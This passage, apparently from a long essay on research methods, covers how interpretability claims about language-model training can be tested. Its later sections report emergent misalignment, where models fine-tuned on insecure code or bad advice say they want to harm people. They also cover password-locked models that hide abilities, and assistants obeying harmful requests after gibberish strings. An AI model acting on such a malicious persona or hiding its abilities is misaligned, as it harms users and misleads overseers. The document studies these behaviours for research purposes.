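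Another method sorts checkpoints into stages by fitting a *hidden Markov model*, which treats training as a series of moves between a limited number of states. Such a model will usually divide a run into stages even if the network changed at a steady rate. The stages become credible when the same boundaries also appear in new runs.

Researchers have made some predictions about development before observing it. In a 2024 study by Snell and others, described by Barez and colleagues, researchers fine-tuned small models on a task and measured how much sooner the ability appeared. They used the trend to predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation. This method predicts which models will have an ability, but it doesn't identify stages within a training run.

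### Which skills come first

One training run can't show that a model regularly learns one skill before another, because any two skills learned at different times will come in some order. If both orders were equally likely, five runs would all have the same order by chance one time in 16, and ten runs one time in 512.

In *Is neural language acquisition similar to natural?*, Voloshina, Serikov and Shavrina (2022) tested checkpoints of two language models on 12 tasks involving word forms, sentence structure and the relations between sentences. They reported that the models picked up information about language early in training, and some parts of grammar before others. They used only one run of each model. The two models also differed in architecture, training text and batch size, so a difference between their results would be hard to interpret.

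The threshold can also determine the order in which tasks appear to be acquired. One of these tasks was to tell singular subjects from plural ones, where guessing is right about half the time. Another was to choose among six depths for a sentence's grammatical tree, where guessing evenly is right about 17 per cent of the time. If "acquired" means 60 per cent accuracy, the model must improve by 10 points on the first task and 43 on the second. Measuring how far accuracy has moved from guessing to its final score on each task removes this bias, but a task that the model never does well can then count as acquired early.

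Language models and children seem to learn individual words in different orders. In 2022, Chang and Bergen compared when each acquires several hundred common words. A word's frequency mattered far more for the models than for the children. Its length, its part of speech and how concrete its meaning is also had markedly different effects in the two.

A model might learn words in partly the same order as children, as Pinker would require of a theory of learning, only because both tend to learn frequent words early. Comparing words of equal frequency would better test whether the model and children share anything else. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, argues that models can help test theories of human language acquisition if researchers control the conditions in which the models learn.

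### Readable before it is effective

*Lagged Coupling* tested whether there is a stage in training when a probe can read information from a model's activations but changing that information does not yet affect the model's answers. It used six sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 12 billion weights, with eight checkpoints and four kinds of task. The author fixed the measures, thresholds and decision rules before collecting the main data.

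From step 1,000 onwards, probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every model size (guessing gives 0.5). The models' own answers improved much more slowly. In the largest model, their AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.91 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint.

In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing them in random directions. In four, all within the first 2,000 steps, it made the answers worse. It helped only once, in the largest model at step 8,000, and the effect was gone by step 16,000. With 48 comparisons at this threshold, we would expect about one positive result by chance.

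According to the study's subtitle, representations become readable "before they become causal", but in most of these models the direction never became causal. The study also had little chance of finding an effect on the answers before the information became readable, because probes already worked almost perfectly at the first checkpoint it examined. Without a test of the untrained models at step 0, we can't tell whether training made the information readable.

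The two preregistered hypotheses were that a single date of onset shifts with model size and that development advances steadily over time. About 35 per cent of the combinations of model, checkpoint and task that the author could score went backwards on the study's index of development. Because the rules were already fixed, the author had to report both hypotheses as indeterminate and could not choose a new threshold that would have produced a trend. A repetition with two sizes of another model, OLMo-2, gave results in the same direction as the main ones, but under the rules two sizes counted only as weak support.

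The failure to find an effect is also less informative for the two largest models. Their measurement noise was about 0.03 on the scale of the answer scores, while the biggest effect anywhere in the study was 0.016, so an effect of that size could easily have gone unnoticed. To show which comes first, a study would need checkpoints from before step 1,000 and an intervention that eventually works.

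## Testing why a capability develops

A researcher who finds attention heads that link verbs to their objects may conclude that the model developed them because it needs them for grammar. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), the AI researcher Naomi Saphra warns against explaining a finished model without looking at how it developed. She compares this to how Europeans once explained why cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests. They thought the host birds were offering hospitality. They would have found it hard to see that cuckoos were exploiting the hosts unless they considered how the cuckoo's behaviour evolved.

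A structure in a finished network may be *vestigial*, like the human tailbone, because it was useful only early in training. It may be a side effect that was never useful. Or it may have mattered mainly because something else depended on it, as complex eyes evolved from simpler organs that could only sense light.

Ablating the structure in the finished network doesn't reliably distinguish these cases, because removing even a useless structure can disrupt the parts that developed alongside it. Saphra accepts that some claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property, can be supported without studying the model's training history. But she recommends repeating any analysis on several checkpoints, which usually takes little extra work.

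### Plausible histories

A series of checkpoints contains many changes, and a researcher who knows how the model turned out can easily pick the ones that seem to lead to that result. The explanation may then resemble what evolutionary biologists call a "just-so story", a plausible but untested account of why a trait evolved. The term comes from Rudyard Kipling's tales of how animals got their features. In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that when one such story failed, their colleagues tended to replace it with another.

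Observation can still rule out some accounts of how a model developed. Saphra and her co-authors found that text classifiers trained with different seeds fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that models became trapped in these clusters during training, but the models in one cluster might just have been slower to reach the other. Across checkpoints, models near the centre of either cluster became more strongly connected to it as training continued, although some other models moved to the better cluster. This counted against the idea that speed explained all the differences. Saphra adds that claims about causes require interventions.

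### Why coming first is not enough

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues studied BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object, which the researchers call *syntactic attention structure*. In three training runs, this structure appeared abruptly during a steep fall in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards, the models began to do much better on grammar tests, such as preferring "These patients do respect themselves" to "These patients do respect himself".

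The attention structure may not have caused the improvement, even though it appeared first. Both could have come from a third change, such as better representations of nouns and verbs, that affected attention first. More training runs with the same result would strengthen the evidence for the order but wouldn't rule out a third change.

There was also a reason to doubt the causal claim. Across 25 fully trained BERT models with different random seeds, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the strength of the attention structure and performance on grammar. (They report R<sup>2</sup> values of −2,821 for loss and −317 for grammar, which are hard to interpret because squared correlations can't be negative.) However, the structure could still be necessary, because all 25 models may have had enough of it that having more made no difference.

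### Suppressing a structure during training

To test the claim, Chen and colleagues changed what the models were trained to do. They added a term to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically connected words)

A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. Three models were trained with each setting and compared after 100,000 steps.

| Syntactic attention | Ordinary loss (lower is better) | Grammar score | Score on other language tasks |
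|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training lowered the grammar score, and the abrupt improvement no longer clearly appeared. But the suppressed models kept about 70 per cent of the ordinary models' advantage over guessing, which would score 0.5. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar is therefore too strong. They also say that models eventually develop other ways to represent some of what they lost.

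The penalty also affected more than grammar. Grammatically connected words are often close together, and in the suppressed models the nearest words no longer received most of the attention. The models also became worse at predicting words in general, which could have lowered their grammar scores. A good control would penalise attention between the same number of word pairs, the same distances apart, but with no grammatical connection. If grammar scores fell just as far, that would be evidence against the syntactic part of the explanation.

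Chen and colleagues accept that their penalty may have acted on something closely associated with syntactic attention. But they varied when the structure appeared by lifting the penalty at different times, and grammar consistently improved after the structure appeared. A third change could explain this pattern only if the penalty delayed it too.

The last row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Chen and colleagues describe brief suppression as improving the models, but they chose 3,000 steps because it gave the best loss at this stage of training, and the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Under longer suppression, the penalised models began to learn a different strategy at about step 6,000. If the penalty continued well past this point, the usual spike in syntactic attention never appeared, even after the researchers removed the penalty. Removing it midway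 through this transition produced the worst models.

### Holding part of a network fixed

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, intervened on activations instead of the loss. They trained small two-layer transformers to label a handwritten character that matched one of two labelled characters shown before it. The labels changed at random from one example to the next, so memorising them didn't help. Accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent while the models guessed between the two labels shown, then jumped to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

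For an induction head to do this task, a head in the first layer must attach information about each character to the label that follows it. The induction head must then match the new character to this information and copy the right label to the output. Earlier researchers had concentrated on the matching and often assumed that the copying was easy to learn.

A simplified version of Singh and colleagues' mathematical model shows why three such parts could produce a jump. Suppose a network has to make the product of three numbers *abc* equal to 1, with loss ½(1 − *abc*)<sup>2</sup>. Training then changes *a* at a rate proportional to

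(1 − *abc*) × *bc*

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If *b* and *c* are already 1, it is 0.9, about 90 times as fast. Each part therefore learns slowly until the others have made progress, and then they all speed up together.

To test whether this happens in the transformer, the researchers used *clamping*. They set the activations of some parts to ideal values from the start of training and let the rest of the network learn.

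| What the researchers supplied | How the rest learned |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A jump lasting about 200,000 steps |
| The first-layer head's attention pattern | Much the same |
| All the first layer's work | A jump lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | A short plateau, then a jump lasting about 50,000 steps |
| The first layer's work and matching | Smoothly, with no plateau |
| The first layer's work and copying | Almost smoothly |

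These results fit the explanation that three gradually learned parts interact. A further test also supported this explanation. Adding more kinds of character slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding more labels slowed the learning of copying but not matching. If the division into parts had been wrong, each change might have slowed both.

Clamping makes the other parts learn alongside a perfect component, which would never happen in ordinary training, so they might develop in an unusual way. The second row of the table provides a partial control. Supplying only the attention pattern left the jump in place, so clamping doesn't automatically remove jumps. A stricter control would supply activations of the same size with scrambled contents.

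Singh and colleagues also trained the network with only one of its eight second-layer heads active. Each head could learn the task alone, though more slowly than all eight together. The head that developed second in the full network was the third slowest when trained alone. So the order in which heads develop in an ordinary run can depend on how they interact, and is a poor guide to what each could have learned alone.

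Baherwani and colleagues tested the more specific claim that models are slow to acquire some abilities because the right attention pattern is hard to find. They trained a small transformer on a task in which each output digit depended on three of 16 input digits. Learning normally involved long plateaus and sudden jumps. When the researchers biased attention towards the right digits throughout training, the model learned smoothly and almost instantly. This is good evidence that the difficulty of finding the right pattern caused the delay in that task. Running the same experiment on ordinary text would require first deciding what the right attention pattern is.

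### Copying before suppression

Dahiya and Blondin traced the dip in the Pythia models to copying that develops before suppression. Part of their evidence came from transplanting the suppressing head's final weights into early checkpoints, which closed 35 to 68 per cent of the gap between the early and final models.

Transplanting any weights from the finished model might have helped. As a control, Dahiya and Blondin transplanted eight randomly chosen heads at once, which closed at most 11 per cent of the gap. This control was slightly too easy to beat, because they had excluded the 20 heads that most directly promote the right name. In the model with 410 million weights, adding eight such heads to the original transplant raised the share of the gap closed from 68 to 88 per cent, so suppression is only part of what the early models lacked.

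The head had to learn to do something different, not just do the same thing more strongly. If the early head had already been suppressing the repeated name, but too weakly, amplifying its output should have helped. Multiplying the output by 16 moved the average gap between the names only from −0.75 to −0.54.

A transplanted head receives activations from a partly trained network, which are unlike those it received at the end of training. It might fail for that reason alone, so a successful transplant is more informative than a failed one would have been.

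Dahiya and Blondin tested the other half of their explanation by replacing the output of the suspected copying heads with its average over sentences in which no name was repeated. They chose the heads using one set of sentences and tested them on others. In the main model, which has 160 million weights, replacing the output raised the gap by 0.80. When they changed the name that the heads read at its first mention, the heads' output shifted towards the new name, which supports describing them as copying heads.

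They also compared these heads with 200 other sets of heads from the same layers that had similar attention and output. On the sentences used for this comparison, replacing the chosen heads raised the gap by 1.09, and no other set raised it by more than 0.06. But in a separately trained model of the same size, replacing the chosen heads raised the gap by 0.319 and the largest increase from any other set was 0.316, so the evidence that these particular heads caused the dip is much weaker in that model.

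The experiments also counted against a rival explanation, that the early models detect the repetition and give the repeated name an extra boost. If they did, two mentions should raise the name's logit by more than the sum of the increases from each mention alone. In all four models, two mentions raised it by less than that sum.

None of this tests whether suppression develops *because* of copying. One test would be to hold back the copying heads for the first few thousand steps of training. If suppression then appeared late by a similar amount, it would probably depend on copying. If it appeared at the usual time, the order would need another explanation. Holding back the same number of other heads in a second run would show whether interference of any kind delays suppression.

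### Corpora that happen to have a property

A common explanation for why a model learned something is that its training data contained enough examples. In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) showed that the obvious test of such a claim can be misleading. They generated training data with *probabilistic finite automata*, simple programs that move randomly between states with fixed probabilities and print a symbol at each move. They treated learning what happens in a given state as one task.

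An automaton affects both how often a state occurs in its corpus and how hard that state is to learn. Training a network on a corpus from each of many automata would therefore not by itself show whether networks do better on a state because it occurs more often. To separate the two effects, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues wrote an algorithm that could make any of the automata produce a corpus with a chosen number of visits to the state.

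Suppose, for example, that half of the automata are simple and half are complicated. Nine in ten simple automata produce 10 visits to the state, and the rest produce 100. For complicated automata, the proportions are reversed.

| Visits | Error, simple automata | Error, complicated automata | Average error in corpora that happen to have this many visits | Average error when every automaton must produce this many |
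|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

More visits reduce the error for both kinds of automaton. But the average error is higher in the corpora that happen to have more visits, because most of those corpora come from complicated automata.

Something like this happened in the real experiment. The researchers generated 952 random automata with 50 states each and applied the intervention to 97 of them. Corpora that happened to have a property showed the opposite trend from corpora made to have it. The researchers attribute this to other features of automata that rarely produce the task.

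The same method can test whether a network's design makes a task hard to learn. One task was to recognise strings with an odd number of *b*s. When the researchers increased the number of examples, the error of LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time, fell to about a tenth of the transformers' error. The transformers stopped improving. Too few examples can't explain that difference, since both kinds of network had the same data. (The comparison used the best of ten training runs for each design, so it doesn't describe a typical run.)

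Even this intervention can't change only one property of a corpus. Fitting more visits into 500 strings may make the strings longer or leave less room for other tasks. The researchers also tried fixing the number of strings that contained at least one visit, instead of the total number of visits. The results of both versions differed from the correlational result, but their curves had different shapes from each other. A claim about the effect of "more examples" should therefore specify what else stayed the same.

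Removing data from ordinary text creates similar problems. If a researcher deletes every sentence in which a verb such as "lives" or "runs" follows "he" or "she", the corpus also becomes smaller and loses much of its text about individual people. As a control, the researcher could train a second model on the original corpus after deleting the same number of other sentences of similar length and subject. Even if the model trained without the "he" and "she" sentences still learned the "-s" ending, it might have learned it from sentences such as "the dog barks", so the result wouldn't show that it needed no examples of the ending.

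### Tracing a structure to training examples

Retraining a model for every group of examples that might matter is rarely practical. *Data attribution* methods estimate the effect of examples without doing so. Barez and colleagues survey several kinds, including one called TracIn that uses the training run itself. A training step on example *z* moves the weights a small distance η in the direction that lowers the loss on *z*. To a first approximation, this changes any other measure *f* of the network by

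−η ∇*f* · ∇loss(*z*)

where ∇ gives the rate of change with respect to each weight. The result is positive if the step that helps with *z* also increases *f*, which might be the strength of an induction head. Adding up these changes whenever the model trained on *z* gives an estimate of its influence.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used influence estimates to trace induction heads in a 14-million-weight Pythia model back to training examples. A small share of the examples had most of the influence. The induction heads had many of these influential examples in common, while other kinds of head had different ones. The influential examples were spread evenly through the training data, so the influence did not come from one unusual batch.

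The model could begin to form induction heads without most of those influential examples, so the heads may not have arisen because of them in particular. When the researchers ignored a random 95 per cent of examples during training, which would have excluded about 95 per cent of the influential ones, the heads' scores still rose noticeably. Other examples presumably taught the model the same thing.

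Attribution methods like TracIn describe the training run that took place, so they can miss that later examples might have made up for the absence of an earlier one. An estimate of influence is therefore best treated as a prediction about retraining. To test it, a researcher can train one small model without the supposedly influential examples and another without the same number of random ones. If the structure forms just as early in both models, the estimate was wrong about which examples were needed.

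### Models too large to retrain

Nearly all these experiments used small models, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of their work. A larger model has more attention heads and is trained on more varied data, so it may have other ways to learn the same thing. However, researchers can still use an explanation from a small model to decide what to look for in a large model's checkpoints.

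Dahiya and Blondin ran a similar test on Pythia models of 6.9 and 12 billion weights. Replacing the activations at the second mention of the repeated name raised the gap in favour of the right name by 0.84 and 0.43 in early checkpoints, but lowered it by 4.1 and 4.0 in the finished models. The same reversal occurs in the small models, so information from that position seems to be harmful early and useful later at every size. This doesn't show that the larger models have the same copying and suppressing heads, and Dahiya and Blondin limit their detailed explanation to the three models in which they tested it.

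*Continued training* offers a more direct test when early checkpoints are available. A researcher could start two copies of a Pythia model from step 1,000, hold back the copying heads in one, and see when suppression develops in each. Training each copy to step 4,000 would take only about 2 per cent of the steps in a full run, so this test would be affordable for some models that are much too expensive to train from the beginning.

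Training a finished model further takes even less compute, but it only tests whether extra examples can improve an ability in the model as it is now. Even if they do, the model may originally have learned the ability from something else, and may already have had most of the mechanism before the extra training. Comparing it with a copy trained for equally long on ordinary text would show how much of the improvement came from the chosen examples. A failure to improve is also hard to interpret, because the period in which the model could have learned the ability may have passed, as happened when Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention for too long.

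Attribution avoids most of the computation that retraining requires, but it requires the training data, and methods such as TracIn also require checkpoints. Outside researchers often have neither. To explain why an ability developed in a model released with only its final weights, they have to rely largely on evidence from smaller models that seem to share the ability.

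## Constructs that no result can count against

Mechanistic and developmental explanations often rely on constructs, such as features, hidden abilities, personas and a preference for simplicity. It is normal in science to posit things that nobody has observed. Astronomers had good reason to posit Neptune before anyone had seen it, because the planet that would explain Uranus's orbit also had to be in a particular part of the sky, where they could look for it. But in a play by Molière, a medical student explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to make people sleep. The only evidence for this power is the sleep it is supposed to explain. Krashen's distinction between acquired and learned knowledge had a similar fault.

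### Measuring something nobody can see

One remedy is to give a term an *operational definition*, based on the procedure for measuring it. For example, "this model knows French" might mean that it scores at least 80 per cent on a certain translation test. Such a definition is clear, but it leaves no room to ask whether the test is good, and a different test would define a different kind of knowledge.

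The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl offered a less restrictive standard in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). A test has *construct validity* if it measures the unobserved attribute it is meant to measure. To show this, researchers have to state how the attribute relates to other attributes and, at some points, to things they can observe. A theory of anxiety might imply that people who score high on a questionnaire will have faster heartbeats before an exam. If they don't, the questionnaire may not measure anxiety, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. Blaming the questionnaire is less plausible if its scores have already predicted several other kinds of observation.

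For any construct, we can ask how researchers measure it independently of what it explains, what result would count against it, and whether the people who use it have ever accepted such a result. The last question matters because, as Popper conceded, determined defenders can protect almost any claim from contrary evidence.

### The true features of a network

The *linear representation hypothesis* is that networks represent features as directions in their activations. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes a strong form, that networks represent all their features this way, from a weak form, that they represent some this way.

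The weak form of the linear representation hypothesis says that some features are represented linearly. A few good examples prove it, but no counterexample can refute it, as with the claim that white ravens exist. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, complain that a defender can always say a non-linear feature "wasn't one of the *some* features". This is a problem when researchers cite the hypothesis to justify using linear methods on a new feature, because the weak form doesn't imply that the new feature is linear. The survey counted 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, up from two in 2022, and many of them used the hypothesis to justify a method.

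The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis can be falsified, and there is considerable evidence against it. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral. A type of recurrent network stores a token's position in concentric layers, using the size of the activations rather than their direction. Barez and colleagues conclude that linear representation is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

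Lee, Canby and colleagues propose a version that researchers can test one feature at a time. They first fix the model, the place in the network, the dataset, a measure of error and a tolerance ε. The network represents the feature linearly if there are weights *W* and *b* such that

average error of (*W* × activations + *b*) ≤ ε

Whether the network uses the feature is a separate claim, which requires an intervention.

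This version is falsifiable, but it doesn't settle the argument about circles. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle. For each day, a linear formula can score how far a point lies from the centre in that day's direction. The highest of the seven scores will always identify the right day, so the days would count as linearly represented. The survey lists them as a counterexample, but they are one only if "linear" means that each feature has a single direction and varies in strength along it.

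*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), by contrast, argues that combinations of linear features can explain much of this rich geometry, because they reproduce structure in the data. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is "a family" of hypotheses. Anyone who reports evidence for or against it therefore has to say which one they tested.

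Changing the definition of a feature is sometimes legitimate. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes could tell black discs from white ones only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, but probes for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move were 99 per cent accurate at the fourth layer. A black disc belongs to that player on black's turns but not on white's, so a linear probe can't work out the colour by adding up evidence about whose disc it is and whose turn it is. The new claim about ownership could have failed, because the new probes might have done no better, whereas no result could have counted against a claim only that the network must represent *something* linearly.

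Abandoning linearity altogether would make these explanations even harder to test. Sutter and colleagues describe a rival hypothesis that networks may store information in any non-linear form. No result could count against this hypothesis, because unrestricted maps can fit almost anything.

### More features than dimensions

The *superposition hypothesis* is that networks represent more features than their activations have dimensions. Each of GPT-2 small's running lists contains 768 numbers, so at most 768 directions can all be at right angles to one another. But two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, so the space can hold many more directions that barely interfere with one another.

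The idea became popular through a 2022 study of very small networks, published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for interpretability research. The study included a warning that it was very unclear which of its findings would generalise to real networks.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes the hypothesis easier to test by separating how a network stores a feature from how later layers read it. Suppose a network with two dimensions stores "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8). These directions overlap, but a later layer can read "cat" along (1, −0.75), which gives 1 for "cat" and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for "happy". If the network adds a third feature in a new direction, no way of reading "cat" can ignore both others. The resulting errors are tolerable only if few features are active at once. The paper derives limits that relate the number of features to how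 many are active and how precisely the next layer can read them. These limits could rule out a claim about how many features a layer contains.

Counting a real network's features is much harder. Researchers often cite neurons that respond to several unrelated things as evidence of superposition, but Barez and colleagues point out that such neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for every feature. They add that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features in networks without superposition.

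The researcher also chooses the size of the autoencoder's dictionary. Smith imagines a model that represents three colours and three shapes with six features. A large enough dictionary could instead contain nine entries, one for each combination of colour and shape. An even larger one could have an entry for every training example. Finding more entries with a bigger dictionary therefore doesn't show that the network has more features.

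If an autoencoder fails to find a network's features, someone defending the idea that those features exist can blame the autoencoder, and is sometimes right. When Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 equally common features, one autoencoder design captured about 67 per cent of the variation but recovered only three features. Another design recovered 99.9 per cent of them. However, the researchers had given every design the right number of features and the right average number active at once, and nobody knows these numbers for a real language model.

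Researchers could make the same excuse if a real network had no set of true features. A failed decomposition would count against the existence of true features only if researchers had first shown that their method would probably find them in a network of that kind if they existed. Random baselines test whether an apparent success is meaningful, but they don't make a failure informative. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority based on how useful they were as a tool, and left open whether networks have true features.

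Smith argues that saying a network has "an Arabic feature" only begins to explain how it recognises Arabic. The feature might respond to the Arabic alphabet or to Arabic grammar, which would require very different mechanisms. A network might also have learned something without having a feature for it. For example, a chess program could move knights correctly because of many small circuits, none of which represents the rule. Until researchers say what activates the Arabic feature and what it changes, citing it explains little more than saying that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

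### Abilities that a model does not show

Developers sometimes say that a model has an ability it doesn't show. For example, a model that has read both good and bad code may write bad code because bad code is the more likely continuation of the text it was given.

Linguists make a similar distinction between *competence*, a speaker's idealised knowledge of a language, and *performance*, what the speaker does with it. Millière notes that memory limits, distractions and slips of the tongue can hide competence.

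This distinction could excuse any mistake, but it becomes testable when a linguist names the obstacle and predicts how people will do without it. Few people can follow "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" when they first hear it. If the problem is memory, they should do better when they can see the sentence and take their time. If they still can't work out what died, the claim that they know the rule is less credible.

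The wider the supposed gap between competence and performance, the less people's speech can count against a theory of competence. Millière discusses Gabe Dupre's philosophical argument that, if the gap is large, a language model trained on what people say may reveal little about their competence. Linguists who believe in a large gap therefore need other evidence, such as evidence from child development. Many linguists don't accept that the gap is so large.

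With an AI model, researchers usually try to remove the obstacle by changing the prompt or by *fine-tuning*, which means training the model further on a chosen dataset. If nothing limits these changes, researchers will almost always succeed, because a prompt can contain the answer and enough fine-tuning can teach a model something it never knew.

A testable claim might be that, after fine-tuning on at most 50 examples, the model will answer at least 80 per cent of 1,000 new questions correctly. Researchers could fine-tune an early checkpoint, which they believe lacks the ability, on the same 50 examples. If it also reached 80 per cent, the examples probably taught it the task, and they could have taught the finished model too. If it reached only 20 per cent, it would be more plausible that the finished model had a hidden ability. But the finished model might just learn faster, so the researchers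 should also compare how quickly the two models learn a task that is new to both.

If the finished model fails, a defender may say that it needed 500 examples, but that is a different claim and requires a new test. The original failure is more informative if the procedure has worked on models known to have a hidden ability. In 2024, Greenblatt and others trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password. A few good demonstrations often restored the ability without the password.

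Researchers do accept evidence against hidden abilities. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses the common view that *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, mostly draws out abilities the model already has. It cites one study that supports this view, in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their original training text. But in another study, small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire the ability from scratch. The paper concludes that nobody understands well how far the view is true.

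### The character behind the answers

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic propose that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, or *personas*, from its training text. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, "the Assistant", whose traits largely determine how the finished AI behaves.

On this theory, training a model to give a certain response makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. This would explain *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also says that it wants to harm people, since someone who inserts security flaws unasked may be malicious. It would also explain why the effect disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because the character is then only following instructions.

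The theory was partly built around these results, so they are limited evidence for it. Changing the original training text tests it more directly. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better.

Researchers can also measure personas separately from the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Anthropic's *persona vectors* are patterns in a model's activations that control character traits. In GPT-4o, a feature that was active on quotations from morally questionable characters also became more active after fine-tuning made the model misaligned. Strengthening this feature made the misaligned behaviour more common, and weakening it made the behaviour less common. Measuring such a pattern without altering it gives weaker evidence. *Emergent Misalignment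 Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) criticises a rival account for relying on these measurements without reporting any ablation or steering.

Marks and colleagues say that behaviour very unlike that of any human, fictional character or other persona would count against their theory. But they add that this is often hard to judge, and the available personas include chatbots and video game characters, so the theory rules out less than it first seems to.

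They also explain away some apparent counterexamples. AI assistants have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and have obeyed harmful requests after reading a string of gibberish. They suggest that the model is still trying to simulate the Assistant but doing it badly, as a novelist might accidentally give a character a false belief about physics. This is again the distinction between competence and performance, and researchers can treat it the same way. If a lack of mathematical ability causes the error about 9.11, models that reliably compare decimals in other contexts should not make it. If they still do, limited ability is a poor explanation.

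Another experiment tested whether the Assistant's preferences affect text that the Assistant is not writing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin toss, in which heads meant a probability problem and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. It continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many versions, the model before post-training usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Marks and colleagues say that observations like this one do little to decide between several views of how much of a model's behaviour comes from its persona. Until supporters of each view say what their view predicts here, the experiment can't count against any of them.

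### Personas that do not fit together

If fine-tuning makes the Assistant malicious, we might expect the model to describe itself as malicious. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned copies of the language model Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each copy whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI.

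| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical, financial and sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The copies trained on code, security and law also tended to disown their harmful answers. When the researchers showed the insecure-code model one of its own answers beside an alternative, it picked its own 97 per cent of the time if the answer was harmless but only 14 per cent if it was very harmful.

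A defender of the theory could say that these models had adopted the persona of a hypocrite. That may be true, but if researchers can infer honest villains from one result and hypocrites from the other, neither result tests the theory. They could test the hypocrite explanation by checking whether features associated with lying become active when the model calls itself aligned.

Weckauff and colleagues note that the theory doesn't predict how coherent a persona will be. They suggest that fine-tuning may change harmful behaviour and self-description separately, partly because the activation directions for the two were almost at right angles. The angle is weak evidence, since two directions picked at random in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost at right angles.

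Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, tested the more specific idea that if fine-tuning only makes the Assistant darker, the model should still be able to play other characters as well as before. They asked models to answer questionnaires as 100 different people. GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings 19 per cent of the time before fine-tuning, 73 per cent after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 48 per cent after fine-tuning on secure code.

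Repeated answers to the same question also became less consistent. Across four models, the measure of consistency fell by an average of 75 per cent after training on insecure code and 60 per cent after training on secure code. Most of the drop therefore occurred with either kind of fine-tuning, but it was larger with insecure code in every model. GPT-4o could still look up numbers in a table perfectly when instructed to, so it had not just lost the ability to follow the response format.

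These results count against the idea that a darker Assistant is the whole explanation. Costa and Vicente keep that idea but add that harmful training damages the mechanism for simulating characters. This addition predicts similar damage from other harmful datasets, so it isn't ad hoc. They tested three, and consistency fell further than it did after training on good medical advice. Their other measure, how much the average answers differed between characters, rose by only 4 to 16 per cent, and several of these increases were small compared with the uncertainty.

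### Simple because the network learned it

Researchers often explain what a network learned by saying that training tends to produce simple solutions. If their only reason for calling a solution simple is that the network learned it, the explanation is circular.

The transformers that Li and colleagues trained to form questions illustrate the problem, because they learned different rules with different seeds. If "simple" means "what the network learned", the same rule was simple in some runs and not in others. If one rule was simpler for this architecture in every run, many runs still learned the other rule. Simplicity could still make one result more likely, but researchers would then have to say by how much.

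The length of a program is one independent measure of simplicity. A very short program can check whether a string contains an odd number of *b*s, but in Snæbjarnarson and colleagues' experiment, transformers learned this task much less well than LSTMs did. This result counts against the claim that transformers easily learn any task a short program can do. Someone could reply that the task isn't simple *for a transformer*, but they would need evidence other than the transformer's poor performance.

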